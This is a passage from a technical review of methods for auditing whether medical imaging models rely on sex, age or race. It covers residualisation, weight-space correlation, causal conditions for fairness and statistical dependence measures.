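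Before matching, erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and disease, by as much as 0.09 for glaucoma in PAPILA, a small retinal collection. After matching, no drop exceeded 0.005, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect. (PAPILA had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well as age.) For cardiomegaly, matching on age alone left a small drop, which disappeared after matching on sex too. An auditor who matched only on age would have attributed that drop to biology, when it came from the model's use of sex. The negligible effect of sex in Kim and colleagues' data may be consistent with this result, because it is an average over ten findings and could hide an effect on one of them.

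Sharma concludes that the models relied on shortcuts in every case. The evidence is decent but not conclusive, because the test is much better at ruling out large overlaps than small ones. When he artificially shifted glaucoma patients' features toward greater age, erasure lowered performance by 0.125 in the full data but by only 0.007 in the matched test, because the retrained classifier had recovered most of the lost signal from other features. The test could miss a real overlap between ageing and disease for the same reason.

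He also found that fine-tuning can change how closely a model's predictions track an attribute. When he fine-tuned part of a retinal model on PAPILA, its AUROC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, but among healthy eyes the correlation between the glaucoma score and the patient's age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. An audit of frozen features therefore doesn't carry over to a model that a hospital later fine-tunes.

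### Why removing race did not narrow the race gap

Kim and colleagues also measured a race gap for each model and finding, defined as the highest AUROC among White, Black, Asian and other patients minus the lowest. The gap averaged 0.069 across nine models, far more than the 0.0015 by which removing race lowered the overall AUROC. In the six models on which they tested removal, subtracting race narrowed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070, while subtracting heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079. They conclude that how much a model encodes an attribute, how much it uses that attribute and how much its performance differs between subgroups are separable quantities.

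The conclusion is probably right, but the gap of 0.069 is weak evidence for it. The gap is the best group's AUROC minus the worst group's, which would be above zero even for a model that performs equally well on every group, because each AUROC is estimated from a limited number of patients. Averaged over the findings, the groups' AUROCs were nearly equal, between 0.752 and 0.767. Much of the 0.069 may therefore be noise, and no method of removing race information would reduce that part.

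Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers separately in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, resampling patients to account for chance. They found no significant race difference in AUROC in any classifier. But false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers in one dataset, with a median difference of 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 classifiers in the other, with a median difference of 6.

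These results are compatible because a group's AUROC depends only on how patients rank within that group. If a model adds the same amount to every Black patient's score, sick Black patients still score above healthy ones as often as before. But if the hospital applies one threshold to everyone, more of the healthy Black patients score above it. A head that used race in the simplest way would add such a constant, so the race gap in AUROC is a poor measure of the effect of removing race. Kim and colleagues found gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in false positive rates by age and race, but measured the AUROC gap in their removal tests.

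A difference in false positive rates between racial groups doesn't prove that a model uses race. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern with an encoder whose parameters were random, so the gap can appear even when the encoder hasn't learned to recognise race. If another illness that resembles the finding is more common in one group, patients in that group who don't have the finding will get higher scores on average, even from a head that responds only to how the lungs look.

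### Comparing the directions of two heads

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) avoids removing anything. The method starts from the weights w of the disease head and the weights v of a probe trained on the same frozen features, and measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

cos(w, v) = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (|w| |v|)

The result is 1 if the heads weight the features in the same proportions and 0 if their weight vectors are at right angles. In the two-feature example, the effusion weights (1, 1) and the sex weights (1, −1) give 0. Before the comparison, the researchers project both sets of weights onto the directions in which the features vary most. They also compare heads for unrelated tasks to see what values arise by chance, and those values cluster tightly around 0.

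They tried the method on a network that recognises whether a fetal ultrasound image shows the head, abdomen, femur or thorax. A probe could identify the scanner with an AUROC of 0.91, but the directions for scanner and body part were nearly unrelated. They then built a shortcut into the training data by taking most images of each body part from a single scanner (700 of the 1,000 femur images, for instance). This made the directions more aligned, while with a balanced dataset their alignment stayed within the range expected by chance. The network's accuracy was about the same in both cases, so it would not have revealed the difference.

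The method also gave a mostly reassuring result for an existing model that predicts premature birth from images of the cervix. The model's direction aligned moderately with that of cervical length, an established sign of risk, and only weakly with that of the scanner. It also aligned moderately with that of pixel spacing, another acquisition variable, although the model receives pixel spacing as an input by design. It aligned most strongly with that of birth weight, but the researchers dismiss this result because the probe could barely predict birth weight (AUROC 0.61), which makes its direction meaningless.

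High alignment also doesn't establish which task depends on the other. In the biased ultrasound data, scanner and body part can each be predicted from the other. A scanner probe trained on those images may have learned to recognise femurs, which would align it with the body-part head even if that head ignored the scanner. Training the probe on balanced images would help to rule this out.

Low alignment can also mislead. Suppose the disease head uses only F₁ and the scanner head uses only F₂. Their cosine is 0, but if F₁ and F₂ rise and fall together from patient to patient, so will the two scores. The projection doesn't solve this because it drops the minor directions without rescaling the others.

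### Shortcuts built into Alzheimer's classifiers

One way to test whether a network will use an attribute is to train it on data where the attribute is strongly correlated with the diagnosis, then test it on data where that correlation no longer holds. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, did this with brain MRI scans from healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. In the biased training sets, most of the healthy people were of one sex and most of the Alzheimer's patients were of the other. The test sets reversed this pattern, so a network that had learned to treat sex as a sign of Alzheimer's would do badly. For comparison, they also trained baseline networks using training and test sets with the same mix of groups.

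Performance fell markedly in the sex experiments, and more for people with Alzheimer's than for healthy people. It fell less in a similar experiment with race. The scans for that experiment came from 658 White and 85 Black participants, so the researchers could not skew the dataset as much as they had for sex. They acknowledge that stronger evidence for race would need more Black participants.

To see whether sex and race caused the errors, the researchers used heat maps to rank brain regions by their influence on each network's output. They calculated how the ranking changed from the baseline network to the biased one, and from the baseline to a network trained to recognise sex or race. For one type of network, the correlation between these two changes was 0.85 and 0.59 in the two sex experiments and 0.32 for race. For another type, the correlations were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.08.

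These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because both changes are measured from the same baseline. Subtracting one ranking from two others can produce a correlation of about 0.5 even if all three are unrelated. In a permutation test that allowed for this, the correlation was significant for both types of network in the first sex experiment and for neither in the second. For race, the only significant result came from the network with the correlation of 0.08, which is hard to explain. The fall in performance is better evidence that the networks learned to use sex, and the evidence that they learned to use race is weak.

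*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, replaces the subtraction with a partial correlation, which discounts whatever both rankings share with the baseline. It also adds an experiment on effusions in CheXpert. The biased training set had 4,975 images of women with an effusion and 4,975 of men without, but only 25 of women without an effusion and 25 of men with one. The partial correlation was about 0.9 with one type of network and 0.8 with another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more images from the two smaller groups.

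In one of these comparisons, a probe recovered sex about equally well from the biased network (AUROC 0.924) and its balanced counterpart (0.909), although the biased network performed far worse on its worst-served group. With the other type of network, bias raised the probe's AUROC from 0.758 to 0.877. Achara and colleagues also removed the direction for sex from the biased classifiers without changing their performance. Those models had a known shortcut that the removal failed to expose, so a small drop in performance after linear residualisation is weak evidence that a model doesn't use an attribute.

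Heat maps show where a network finds its evidence but not what the evidence is, and the same part of a chest X-ray can contain both breast tissue and fluid. Experiments with such extreme training data show that networks can learn these shortcuts. They don't measure how often networks do so in ordinary hospital data, where the associations are much weaker.

### What counts as use

Each method has its own working definition of use, and each gives an answer about a different thing.

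| Method | Evidence of use | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut testing | Unfairness changes along with encoding | A training procedure and dataset |
| Linear residualisation | A new head predicts disease less well without the attribute's linear trace | A set of frozen features |
| Weight-space correlation | The disease and attribute heads weight the features alike | One trained head |
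| Built-in shortcuts | Performance falls when the association between attribute and diagnosis reverses | What a type of network can learn |

The same model can pass one test and fail another. For example, an effusion classifier might add a fixed amount to every man's score. Its error rates would then differ between the sexes, so shortcut testing should flag it if weakening the encoding of sex shrinks the added amount. The result of residualisation depends on the patients. If effusions are more common in men, removing sex may lower the AUROC, but if they are equally common in both sexes, removing it won't lower the AUROC and may even raise it. Weight-space correlation would probably show some alignment in both cases, because it is calculated from the weights of the classifier's head and not from patient data.

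Even when the methods all indicate that a model uses an attribute, researchers may disagree about whether it should. Glaucoma is more common in older people, so a model that raises its score for older-looking eyes may be more accurate on average while sending more healthy older people for unnecessary tests. Sharma considers this a shortcut because the model exploits an association between age and diagnosis in the data. Under Brown and colleagues' definition, it is not a shortcut if it improves accuracy considerably.

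## Should features be independent of the attribute overall, or only given the diagnosis?

When disease rates differ between groups, no useful classifier satisfies both kinds of independence. Take the earlier example, in which 10% of women and 30% of men have an effusion. Suppose a classifier flags a share t of the patients with an effusion and a share u of those without, and that t and u are the same for both sexes, as conditional independence requires. It then flags these shares of all patients:

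women: 0.1t + 0.9u

men: 0.3t + 0.7u

Marginal independence requires the two totals to be equal, which happens only if t = u. But then the classifier flags sick and healthy patients equally often, so its output doesn't help a doctor distinguish them.

In fairness research, marginal independence between a model's predictions and the attribute is called demographic parity, which means equal positive rates in every group. Independence conditional on the diagnosis is called equalised odds, which means equal true-positive and false-positive rates in every group. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removing an attribute from the features overall leads to demographic parity, and removing it within each diagnosis corresponds to equalised odds. An auditor can check either criterion without knowing why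 the groups differ, but has to know why to choose between them. The main result on that choice comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*.

### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram shows variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, explain that an arrow from one variable to another means that forcing the first to change would change the probabilities of the second's values, with all else fixed. A missing arrow is also a strong claim, because it rules out any direct effect. Two variables can be statistically related only if an open path connects them, whichever way its arrows point. In a chain such as disease → image → report, the path is open, but it closes if we hold the middle variable fixed by comparing only patients with the same image. Holding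 a common cause fixed also closes the path between its effects. For example, severity of illness links the use of portable machines to effusions, but the link disappears among equally ill patients. A path through a common effect is closed until we hold that effect fixed. If a ward admits only people with pneumonia or a broken hip, the two conditions may be unrelated in the city, but a patient on the ward without a broken hip must have pneumonia.

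### Counterfactual invariance

Let X(a) be the image a patient would have had if the attribute had been a and everything else had stayed the same, apart from what the attribute itself affects. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to A if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for every patient and every pair of values a and a′.

This is easy to picture for a scanner, since X(a) and X(a′) are images of the same person taken on the same day by two machines, but it is much less clear for race. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) imagine a Black criminal defendant called Bob and ask what it would mean for him to be White. Would he have White parents, or would his parents have had White parents? Would he have grown up in the same neighbourhood, with the same schooling? They don't try to answer these questions. Similar questions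 apply to an X-ray, because Bob's lungs might be different if he had lived a different life.

Even with a clear definition, a hospital normally has only one of the two images. Researchers can try to create the other by editing the one they have, but Veitch and colleagues instead asked what properties an invariant predictor would need to have in ordinary data.

### The theorem of Veitch and colleagues

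Let X₀ be the part of the image that the attribute A does not affect. An invariant predictor can use only X₀, so its predictions are independent of A whenever X₀ is. The theorem follows from checking which paths in the causal graph connect X₀ to A.

In the simplest case for medicine, the disease causes the image. The diagnosis and the attribute are associated either because they have a common cause U (confounding), or because both affect S, whether a patient enters the dataset (selection). The paths are

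X₀ ← Y ← U → A

X₀ ← Y → S ← A

The path created by confounding is open. The path through selection, S, is also open, because S is a common effect and the dataset holds it fixed by including only selected patients. X₀ therefore varies with the attribute A, and marginal independence fails. Both paths run through the diagnosis Y, which is not a common effect on either of them, so comparing patients with the same diagnosis closes both. There may also be parts of the image that both the disease and the attribute affect, but these open no path because they are common effects that are not held fixed. An invariant predictor must therefore be independent of the attribute given the diagnosis.

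Veitch and colleagues also consider data in which the image causes the label, as when a doctor assigns it by looking at the image. The full theorem is

| How the data arose | Path between X₀ and A | An invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Disease causes image | Through Y, as above | f(X) ⊥ A given Y |
| Image causes label, with confounding | X₀ → Y ← U → A | f(X) ⊥ A |
| Image causes label, with selection | X₀ → Y → S ← A | f(X) ⊥ A given Y |

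With confounding, the image and U both cause the label Y. The path through Y is closed unless we compare patients with the same label, so the features should be independent of the attribute overall (marginal independence).

Suppose two skin clinics use different cameras, and each photographs 1,000 lesions, of which 200 are clearly irregular and 100 are borderline. Doctors label the lesions from the photographs. The first clinic counts only the irregular lesions as suspicious, while the second also counts the borderline ones, so the clinic affects both the camera and the label. A model that detects irregular lesions and ignores the camera flags 20% of lesions at each clinic, which satisfies marginal independence. But it flags all 200 suspicious lesions at the first clinic and only 200 of the 300 at the second, so it fails conditional independence even though the camera has no effect on any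 prediction. A developer who penalised that failure would push the model to treat the two cameras differently.

Now suppose both clinics are strict, but the archive introduces selection by keeping every photograph from one clinic and only half of the unsuspicious ones from the other. The same model flags 200 of 1,000 lesions from the first clinic and 200 of 600 from the second, so marginal independence fails. Among lesions with the same label, its output does not depend on the clinic, so conditional independence holds.

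The selection case also assumes what Veitch and colleagues call a purely spurious association, meaning that once we know the attribute A and X₀, the rest of the image contains no further information about the label Y. Without this assumption, a part of the image that A affects could also influence Y. Y would then be a common effect of that part and X₀, and comparing patients with the same label would open a path between X₀ and A.

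Veitch and colleagues tested the theorem on text by training a language model with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, they added meaningless suffixes to common words in product reviews and made the suffixes correlate with the reviewers' ratings. Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the rating causes the text much as a disease causes an image. Swapping the suffixes changed the model's predicted rating in as few as 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty, and strong marginal penalties badly reduced accuracy. In another experiment, where a product's category affected the text of its reviews, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. These results are good evidence that enforcing the wrong condition can make a model worse, though a suffix is far easier to separate from the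 meaning of a review than sex is from the rest of a chest X-ray.

*Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) gives a further argument for conditional independence when the disease causes the image. Its example is pneumonia on chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute. A model's average error is a weighted average of its errors on four groups: women and men with pneumonia, and women and men without. If the model's predictions are independent of sex given the diagnosis, women and men with the same diagnosis have the same average error, so the proportion of women in each diagnosis group does not affect the overall average. Conditional independence, unlike marginal independence, therefore guarantees the same average error at a hospital where pneumonia is more strongly linked to sex, as long as the overall rate of pneumonia and the appearance of the X-rays in each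 of the four groups do not change.

### What causes a medical label?

Castro and colleagues test whether an image causes its label by asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, because the pathologist examines tissue. The biopsy result stands in for the cancer itself, which causes the lesion's appearance. If a doctor instead labels the lesion as benign or suspicious by looking at the photograph, an edit could change the label, so the image causes it. The same is true of an outline that a radiologist draws around an organ or tumour. A model trained on such outlines learns to imitate the people who drew them, which is not quite the same as finding the true boundary.

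A label from a radiologist's report, as in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, is harder to classify. An edit to the X-ray could change what the radiologist writes, but the report may also draw on blood tests and other results, which could matter more than the image. The disease therefore affects the label by two routes:

disease → image → report → label

disease → other tests → report → label

Neither of the theorem's diagrams fits this exactly. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) treats the disease in such cases as an unobserved variable and the label as an imperfect record of it. If the record is accurate, the label can be used in place of the disease, and conditional independence is the natural choice. If radiologists misread the blurry images from portable machines more often, the type of machine affects the label, and a model that ignored the machine would fail a test of conditional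 independence that used those labels.

Biopsy labels have a weakness too. As Castro and colleagues point out, doctors send patients for a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsy results is a biased sample of lesions. Suppose doctors refer patients from one group only when the lesion looks highly suspicious. Entry to the dataset then depends on both the lesion's appearance and the group:

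X₀ → S ← A

This path doesn't run through the diagnosis, so comparing patients with the same diagnosis can't close it. A model that responded only to the lesion would give different average scores to melanoma patients from different groups, because the cancers that reached biopsy would look different. For selection that depends on the image, Anthis and Veitch show that the matching condition is calibration:

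Y ⊥ A given f(X)

If nothing else links the disease to the group, then among patients with the same score, the same proportion in every group has the disease. The label with the clearest causal direction can therefore come from a dataset where neither marginal nor conditional independence is the right target.

### Attributes that cause disease

In all the diagrams so far, the attribute does not cause the disease. Makar and D'Amour state this assumption for their example, where sex and pneumonia are correlated "but not causally related". The assumption is safe for scanners, but age is a cause of many diseases, including Alzheimer's disease.

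If an 80-year-old woman with Alzheimer's were 40 instead, she would almost certainly not have the disease, and her brain scan would not show its effects. A predictor that gave the same answer for both scans would have to ignore the signs of Alzheimer's. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* that if the attribute affects the label, an invariant predictor can't use the image features that the label causes. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove a more general result in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. If every variable a predictor can use is an effect of the attribute, then in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictors are those that give every patient the same answer.

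"Almost all" is used in its technical sense, and the exceptions require effects that cancel exactly, as the effects of sex did in the earlier two-feature example. The theorem allows a model in which the effects of age nearly cancel, but it does mean that full counterfactual invariance to age is the wrong goal for a disease that age causes.

Conditional independence can still make sense. Consider the signs in the image that age affects only by causing the disease:

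A → Y → signs

Among patients with the same diagnosis, this path is closed, so a model that uses only these signs satisfies conditional independence. This is a weaker kind of invariance, in which the prediction would be the same if the patient had been younger but still had the disease. Marginal independence would require the model to discard these signs whenever they were more common in older people.

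Jones and colleagues argue that a model for Alzheimer's should use age, and may even need it as a separate input, because age is a recognised risk factor and will still be one wherever doctors use the model. Conditional independence rules this out because it stops the model from scoring the older of two patients higher when their scans show the same signs. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how much disease rates differ with age and how clear the signs are.

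### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Standard training doesn't encourage a model to use features that reveal an attribute if they don't help predict the label once the signs of disease are known. Jones and colleagues identify three ways a dataset can break this condition. The attribute may be linked to how common the disease is, how it looks, or how people label it.

Groups differ in prevalence when the disease is more common in one than in another. In the Alzheimer's example, the cause is biological. In another example from Jones and colleagues, patients of some races have less access to a dermatology clinic, so the proportion of skin cancers among those who reach it differs by race. If the disease looks the same in each group and the labels are accurate, conditional independence is the appropriate requirement, because the groups differ only in how many patients are sick.

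The same disease can present differently in different groups. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. Health systems can also cause differences. If one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, its scans show more advanced disease. In these cases the attribute affects the signs of disease, so neither kind of independence fits well. To make the features of sick patients the same in both regions, a model would have to discard information about how advanced the disease is, which is some of the best evidence that a patient has it. Jones and colleagues doubt that any general remedy exists apart from collecting better data.

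Breast tissue lies over part of the lungs on a chest X-ray and can make faint signs of pneumonia harder to see. This is a reason to doubt an example from Makar and D'Amour, who consider it plausible that sex hardly alters how pneumonia looks on an X-ray, so that a model could recover the signs of disease without any trace of sex. They say their assumptions don't cover heart conditions on an electrocardiogram, which look very different in children and adults.

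Annotation differs between groups when patients with the same disease get different labels. Jones and colleagues imagine a language model that extracts labels from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. If the languages are spoken in different places, with different scanners, label quality also varies with the scanner. Labels can also differ without anyone making a mistake. When two patients' bones look the same on a CT scan, a doctor may diagnose osteoporosis in the older patient and something else in the younger one, because the likely causes differ with age.

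Mistakes in the labels can reverse the choice between the two conditions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men have a disease, and doctors record all of the men's cases but only 150 of the women's. A perfect classifier flags 200 patients of each sex, so it satisfies marginal independence. But it fails equalised odds when judged by the records, because it flags the 50 women whom the doctors missed. These count as false alarms among the 850 women recorded as healthy, while the men have none. This agrees with Anthis and Veitch, who show that demographic parity is the matching condition when the attribute affects only how the outcome is recorded.

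Equal positive rates don't correct the labels, however. A model trained on these records could satisfy demographic parity by flagging 150 women and 150 men, which would miss a quarter of the cases in each group. Jones and colleagues recommend relabelling the data under a consistent policy.

An auditor who sees only that a disease label is more common in men can't tell whether men are sicker or doctors overlook sick women, and the two explanations call for opposite conditions. Images help only if the auditor knows which features are signs of the disease and whether they look the same in both sexes. Jones and Glocker state that for any training dataset, one can draw opposing causal diagrams that fit the data equally well, and a method that is right under one may be wrong under another, so researchers have to find out how the hospital selected, scanned and diagnosed its patients.

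Knowing the mechanism behind a difference doesn't settle whether a model should use it. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether we would expect the difference to remain in an unbiased setting where doctors might use the model. The effect of age on Alzheimer's would remain, but differences caused by unequal access to a clinic would not. This rule of thumb is useful, but it requires judging what an unbiased setting would look like. Datasets can also contain several of these mechanisms at once, and in 2023 Jones and colleagues knew of no image-analysis method that could remove the unfair differences while preserving the fair ones.

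### Independence without invariance

Even if a developer has chosen the right condition and the model satisfies it, the attribute may still affect many of the predictions. Veitch and colleagues describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and Fawkes and Evans show how far a model that satisfies it can be from invariant.

Their argument starts with the simplest possible case, in which the attribute and the prediction each have two values. There are then only four kinds of patient: those whom the model would flag whatever their sex, those whom it would never flag, those whom it would flag only as women, and those whom it would flag only as men. Suppose it flags 30% of women and 30% of men. Both of these populations fit that result:

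| Kind of patient | Invariant model | Sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as either sex | 30% | 0% |
| Flagged only as a woman | 0% | 30% |
| Flagged only as a man | 0% | 30% |
| Never flagged | 70% | 40% |
| Prediction depends on sex | 0% | 60% |

Both models satisfy marginal independence perfectly. In the sensitive model, sex raises the scores of some patients and lowers the scores of others, and the effects balance out. If the model flagged half of each group, every prediction could depend on sex. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions, including conditional independence given the diagnosis, limits how often predictions would change if the attribute changed. They also show that, for discrete variables, invariant models make up a vanishingly small share of the causal models that satisfy the required independences.

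Anthis and Veitch seem to say the opposite, since they describe counterfactual fairness (counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute) as equivalent to demographic parity or equalised odds in the right setting. The difference is that they assume faithfulness, meaning that causal effects never cancel exactly. This is a common assumption about nature, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is weakest for the models to which people would most like to apply the result, such as those trained with a penalty for depending on sex. Training can reduce that penalty either by making the model ignore sex or by making the effects of sex cancel out.

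A classifier's accuracy limits how many of its predictions can depend on the attribute. If changing the attribute leaves the diagnosis the same, a prediction can change only if it is wrong for one of the two versions of the patient. If a classifier misses 5% of sick women and 5% of sick men, and women would have the men's error rate if they were men, then at most 10% of the predictions for sick patients could depend on sex. For a classifier that misses 20% of each, the limit is 40%, which still allows substantial dependence on sex.

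A model can also be invariant and fail the independence condition, and making a model less sensitive to an attribute does not guarantee more equal error rates. Jung and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and used an image editor to change each person's apparent sex. With ordinary training, the prediction changed for 10.3% of the test images. A method that penalises such changes during training reduced this to 2.5%, but the largest difference in error rates between men and women rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. Jung and colleagues attribute this to traits such as hair length, which is correlated with sex but which the editor is meant to leave unchanged. A network can therefore rely on hair length without its prediction changing when the photograph is edited. The four-point rise is modest, but adding edited photographs to the training data,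 without the penalty, narrowed the gap by only about two points while more than halving the share of changed predictions. Another method narrowed the gap to 32 points, although 9.7% of predictions still changed.

The same thing can happen with hospital scanners. If one hospital has older patients, age is associated with its scanner, but changing the scanner would not change a patient's age. A model that ignores the scanner and uses age can therefore be invariant to the scanner and still give different scores to patients with the same diagnosis at the two hospitals. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that X₀ is linked to the attribute only through the label. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that when there is another link, enforcing independence removes more information than invariance requires. Such links are likely in data pooled from several hospitals, where patients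 differ in many ways besides the disease under study.

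## How is conditional independence measured and tested?

The simplest way to check whether features are independent of an attribute given the diagnosis is to train a separate probe for each diagnosis. To check an effusion classifier, an auditor trains one probe to predict sex from the features of patients with an effusion and another from the features of patients without, then measures each probe's AUROC on new patients with the same diagnosis. If the features are conditionally independent of sex, both AUROCs should be close to 0.5, however much effusion rates differ between the sexes.

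In the earlier example, 10% of women and 30% of men have an effusion, and the classifier's only feature equals the diagnosis. A random man has a higher value than a random woman with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the two tie with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. Ties count as half, so the feature predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.27 + 0.33 = 0.60. Within each diagnosis, the feature is the same for everyone, so the AUROC is 0.50. The overall probe correctly shows that marginal independence fails, but it fails only because more men than women have an effusion.

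Another option is to keep a single probe and balance the test patients so that sex and diagnosis are unrelated. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) did this with CheXpert in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*. They trained a network on images, 95% of which showed either a healthy woman or a man with an effusion. Their probe predicted sex by majority vote among the 30 images with the most similar features. Using the features meant for effusions, it identified sex correctly in 76.5% of the balanced images, compared with about 50% for guessing.

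Probing balanced data can miss a dependence on sex that separate probes for each diagnosis would detect. For example, a feature might be high in sick men and healthy women, and low in sick women and healthy men. In balanced data, this feature alone doesn't predict sex, but within each diagnosis it separates the sexes perfectly.

### What a failed probe leaves open

An AUROC of 0.5 within a diagnosis doesn't prove independence. Suppose that among patients with an effusion, a feature is 0 for every man and either −1 or 1 for women, equally often. A random woman then has a higher value than a random man half the time, so a single-layer probe gets an AUROC of 0.50, while a probe that could square the feature would get 1.00. Real features can behave like this, which is why Kim and colleagues' small neural network could still recover sex after they had subtracted the linear signal for sex from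 the features.

Small groups also make a weak dependence hard to detect. If the test set has 100 women and 300 men with an effusion, even a useless probe will typically have an AUROC anywhere between 0.43 and 0.57.

### Measures of dependence

A dependence measure replaces the probe with a formula that, in theory, equals zero only when the variables are independent. Researchers use such measures to audit features and as penalties in training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) applies three of them to medical images: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy.

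**Distance correlation** is high when patients with similar features also have similar values of the attribute:

dCor(F, A) = dCov(F, A) / √(dCov(F, F) · dCov(A, A))

dCov(F, A)² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ DᵢⱼBᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of patients, Dᵢⱼ is the distance between the features of patients i and j, and Bᵢⱼ is the distance between their attributes. Before multiplying, the auditor centres each table of distances by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back the overall average. The result lies between 0 and 1. With equal numbers of men and women, the feature that is 0 in men and −1 or 1 in women has an ordinary correlation of zero with sex but a distance correlation of 0.67.

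It summarises all the features in one distance, so hundreds of irrelevant features can hide the few that reveal the attribute. In small samples with many features, its value is also well above zero even when the features and the attribute are unrelated. Müller and colleagues had little success using it as a penalty on CheXpert, where their probe still identified sex correctly in 75.7% of images.

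**Mutual information** measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the attribute:

I(F; A) = average of log [P(F, A) / (P(F) P(A))]

In the effusion example, the feature provides about 5% of the information needed to identify a patient's sex, but none among patients with the same diagnosis. Averaging the within-diagnosis values gives the conditional mutual information, I(F; A | Y), which is zero exactly when conditional independence holds.

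The formula requires the probability of every combination of features, which nobody can calculate for a thousand features. The mutual information neural estimator (MINE) gets around this by training a network T on pairs of features and attributes. Some pairs are real, and others combine one patient's features with another patient's attribute. The network learns to give real pairs higher scores, and its scores give a lower bound:

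I(F; A) ≥ average of T over real pairs − log (average of e^T over mixed pairs)

A low estimate may therefore mean only that the network was too small or poorly trained, just as with a failed probe. The estimator also needs retraining whenever the features change.

**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares the features of two groups. It uses a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two sets of features are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(f, f′) = exp(−|f − f′|²/2σ²), where σ sets how far apart two patients can be and still count as similar. For women and men,

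MMD² = average k between women + average k between men − 2 × average k between a woman and a man

If both groups have the same distribution of features, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The MMD depends heavily on σ. For the feature that is 0 in men and −1 or 1 in women, MMD² is 0.35 with σ = 1 but below 0.0001 with σ = 10, because the wide kernel gives every pair of patients nearly the same similarity. Müller and Berens combine kernels with widths from 1/8 to 8 to reduce this dependence.

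They, however, use the MMD to compare their network's features for the disease with its features for the attribute. This doesn't measure independence, because a value of zero means only that the two sets of features have the same distribution. The MMD between a set of features and an exact copy would be zero, even though the copy is completely dependent on the original.

**The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion** (HSIC) extends the kernel idea to continuous attributes such as age:

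HSIC(F, A) = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of patients i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the similarity between their attributes, both centred as before. For an attribute with two values, HSIC is a rescaled MMD² between the groups. Like MMD, HSIC is sensitive to the kernel's width. Its values have no natural scale, so 0.02 could be large in one dataset and small in another.

All four measures are marginal. With a yes-or-no diagnosis, an auditor can make them conditional by calculating them within each diagnosis and averaging. That doesn't work for a continuous Y, such as the volume of fluid around the lung, because hardly any two patients have exactly the same volume. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, introduced a measure for this case called **CIRCE** (conditional independence regression covariance). It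 subtracts whatever Y predicts about the attribute, then checks whether the features are related to the remainder:

CIRCE = ‖average of φ(F) ⊗ (ψ(A, Y) − E[ψ(A, Y) | Y])‖²

Here φ and ψ are the long lists of functions that a kernel implicitly computes, and ⊗ multiplies every item of one list by every item of the other. E[… | Y] is the average among patients with the same Y, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

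In the effusion example, let A be 1 for men and 0 for women. Men make up 75% of the patients with an effusion, so subtracting 0.75 from A leaves a remainder of 0.25 for each of the 300 sick men and −0.75 for each of the 100 sick women, which add up to zero. The feature equals 1 for these patients and 0 for everyone else, so its average product with the remainder is also zero, as conditional independence requires. Without the subtraction, the feature's covariance with sex would be 0.05.

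With suitable kernels, CIRCE is zero only if conditional independence holds. It needs only one regression, which predicts the attribute from Y. Because this regression doesn't involve the features, researchers can fit it in advance on separate patients. If it fits poorly, some of the effect of Y stays in the residual and looks like dependence.

| Measure | Continuous attributes | Conditional on Y |
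|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | Yes | Within each diagnosis only |
| Mutual information (MINE) | Yes | Within each diagnosis only |
| MMD between groups | No, unless cut into groups | Within each diagnosis only |
| HSIC | Yes | Within each diagnosis only |
| CIRCE | Yes | Yes, including continuous Y |

### Shuffling the attribute within each diagnosis

Estimates of these measures are rarely exactly zero, even when the features and the attribute are independent, so an auditor uses a statistical test to determine how large a value chance could produce. A good test seldom reports dependence where there is none (a low false alarm rate) and usually detects dependence where it exists (high power).

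He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, point out that when the conditioning variable has only a few values, the problem reduces to ordinary independence testing, for which good methods exist. For an effusion classifier and sex, the auditor would

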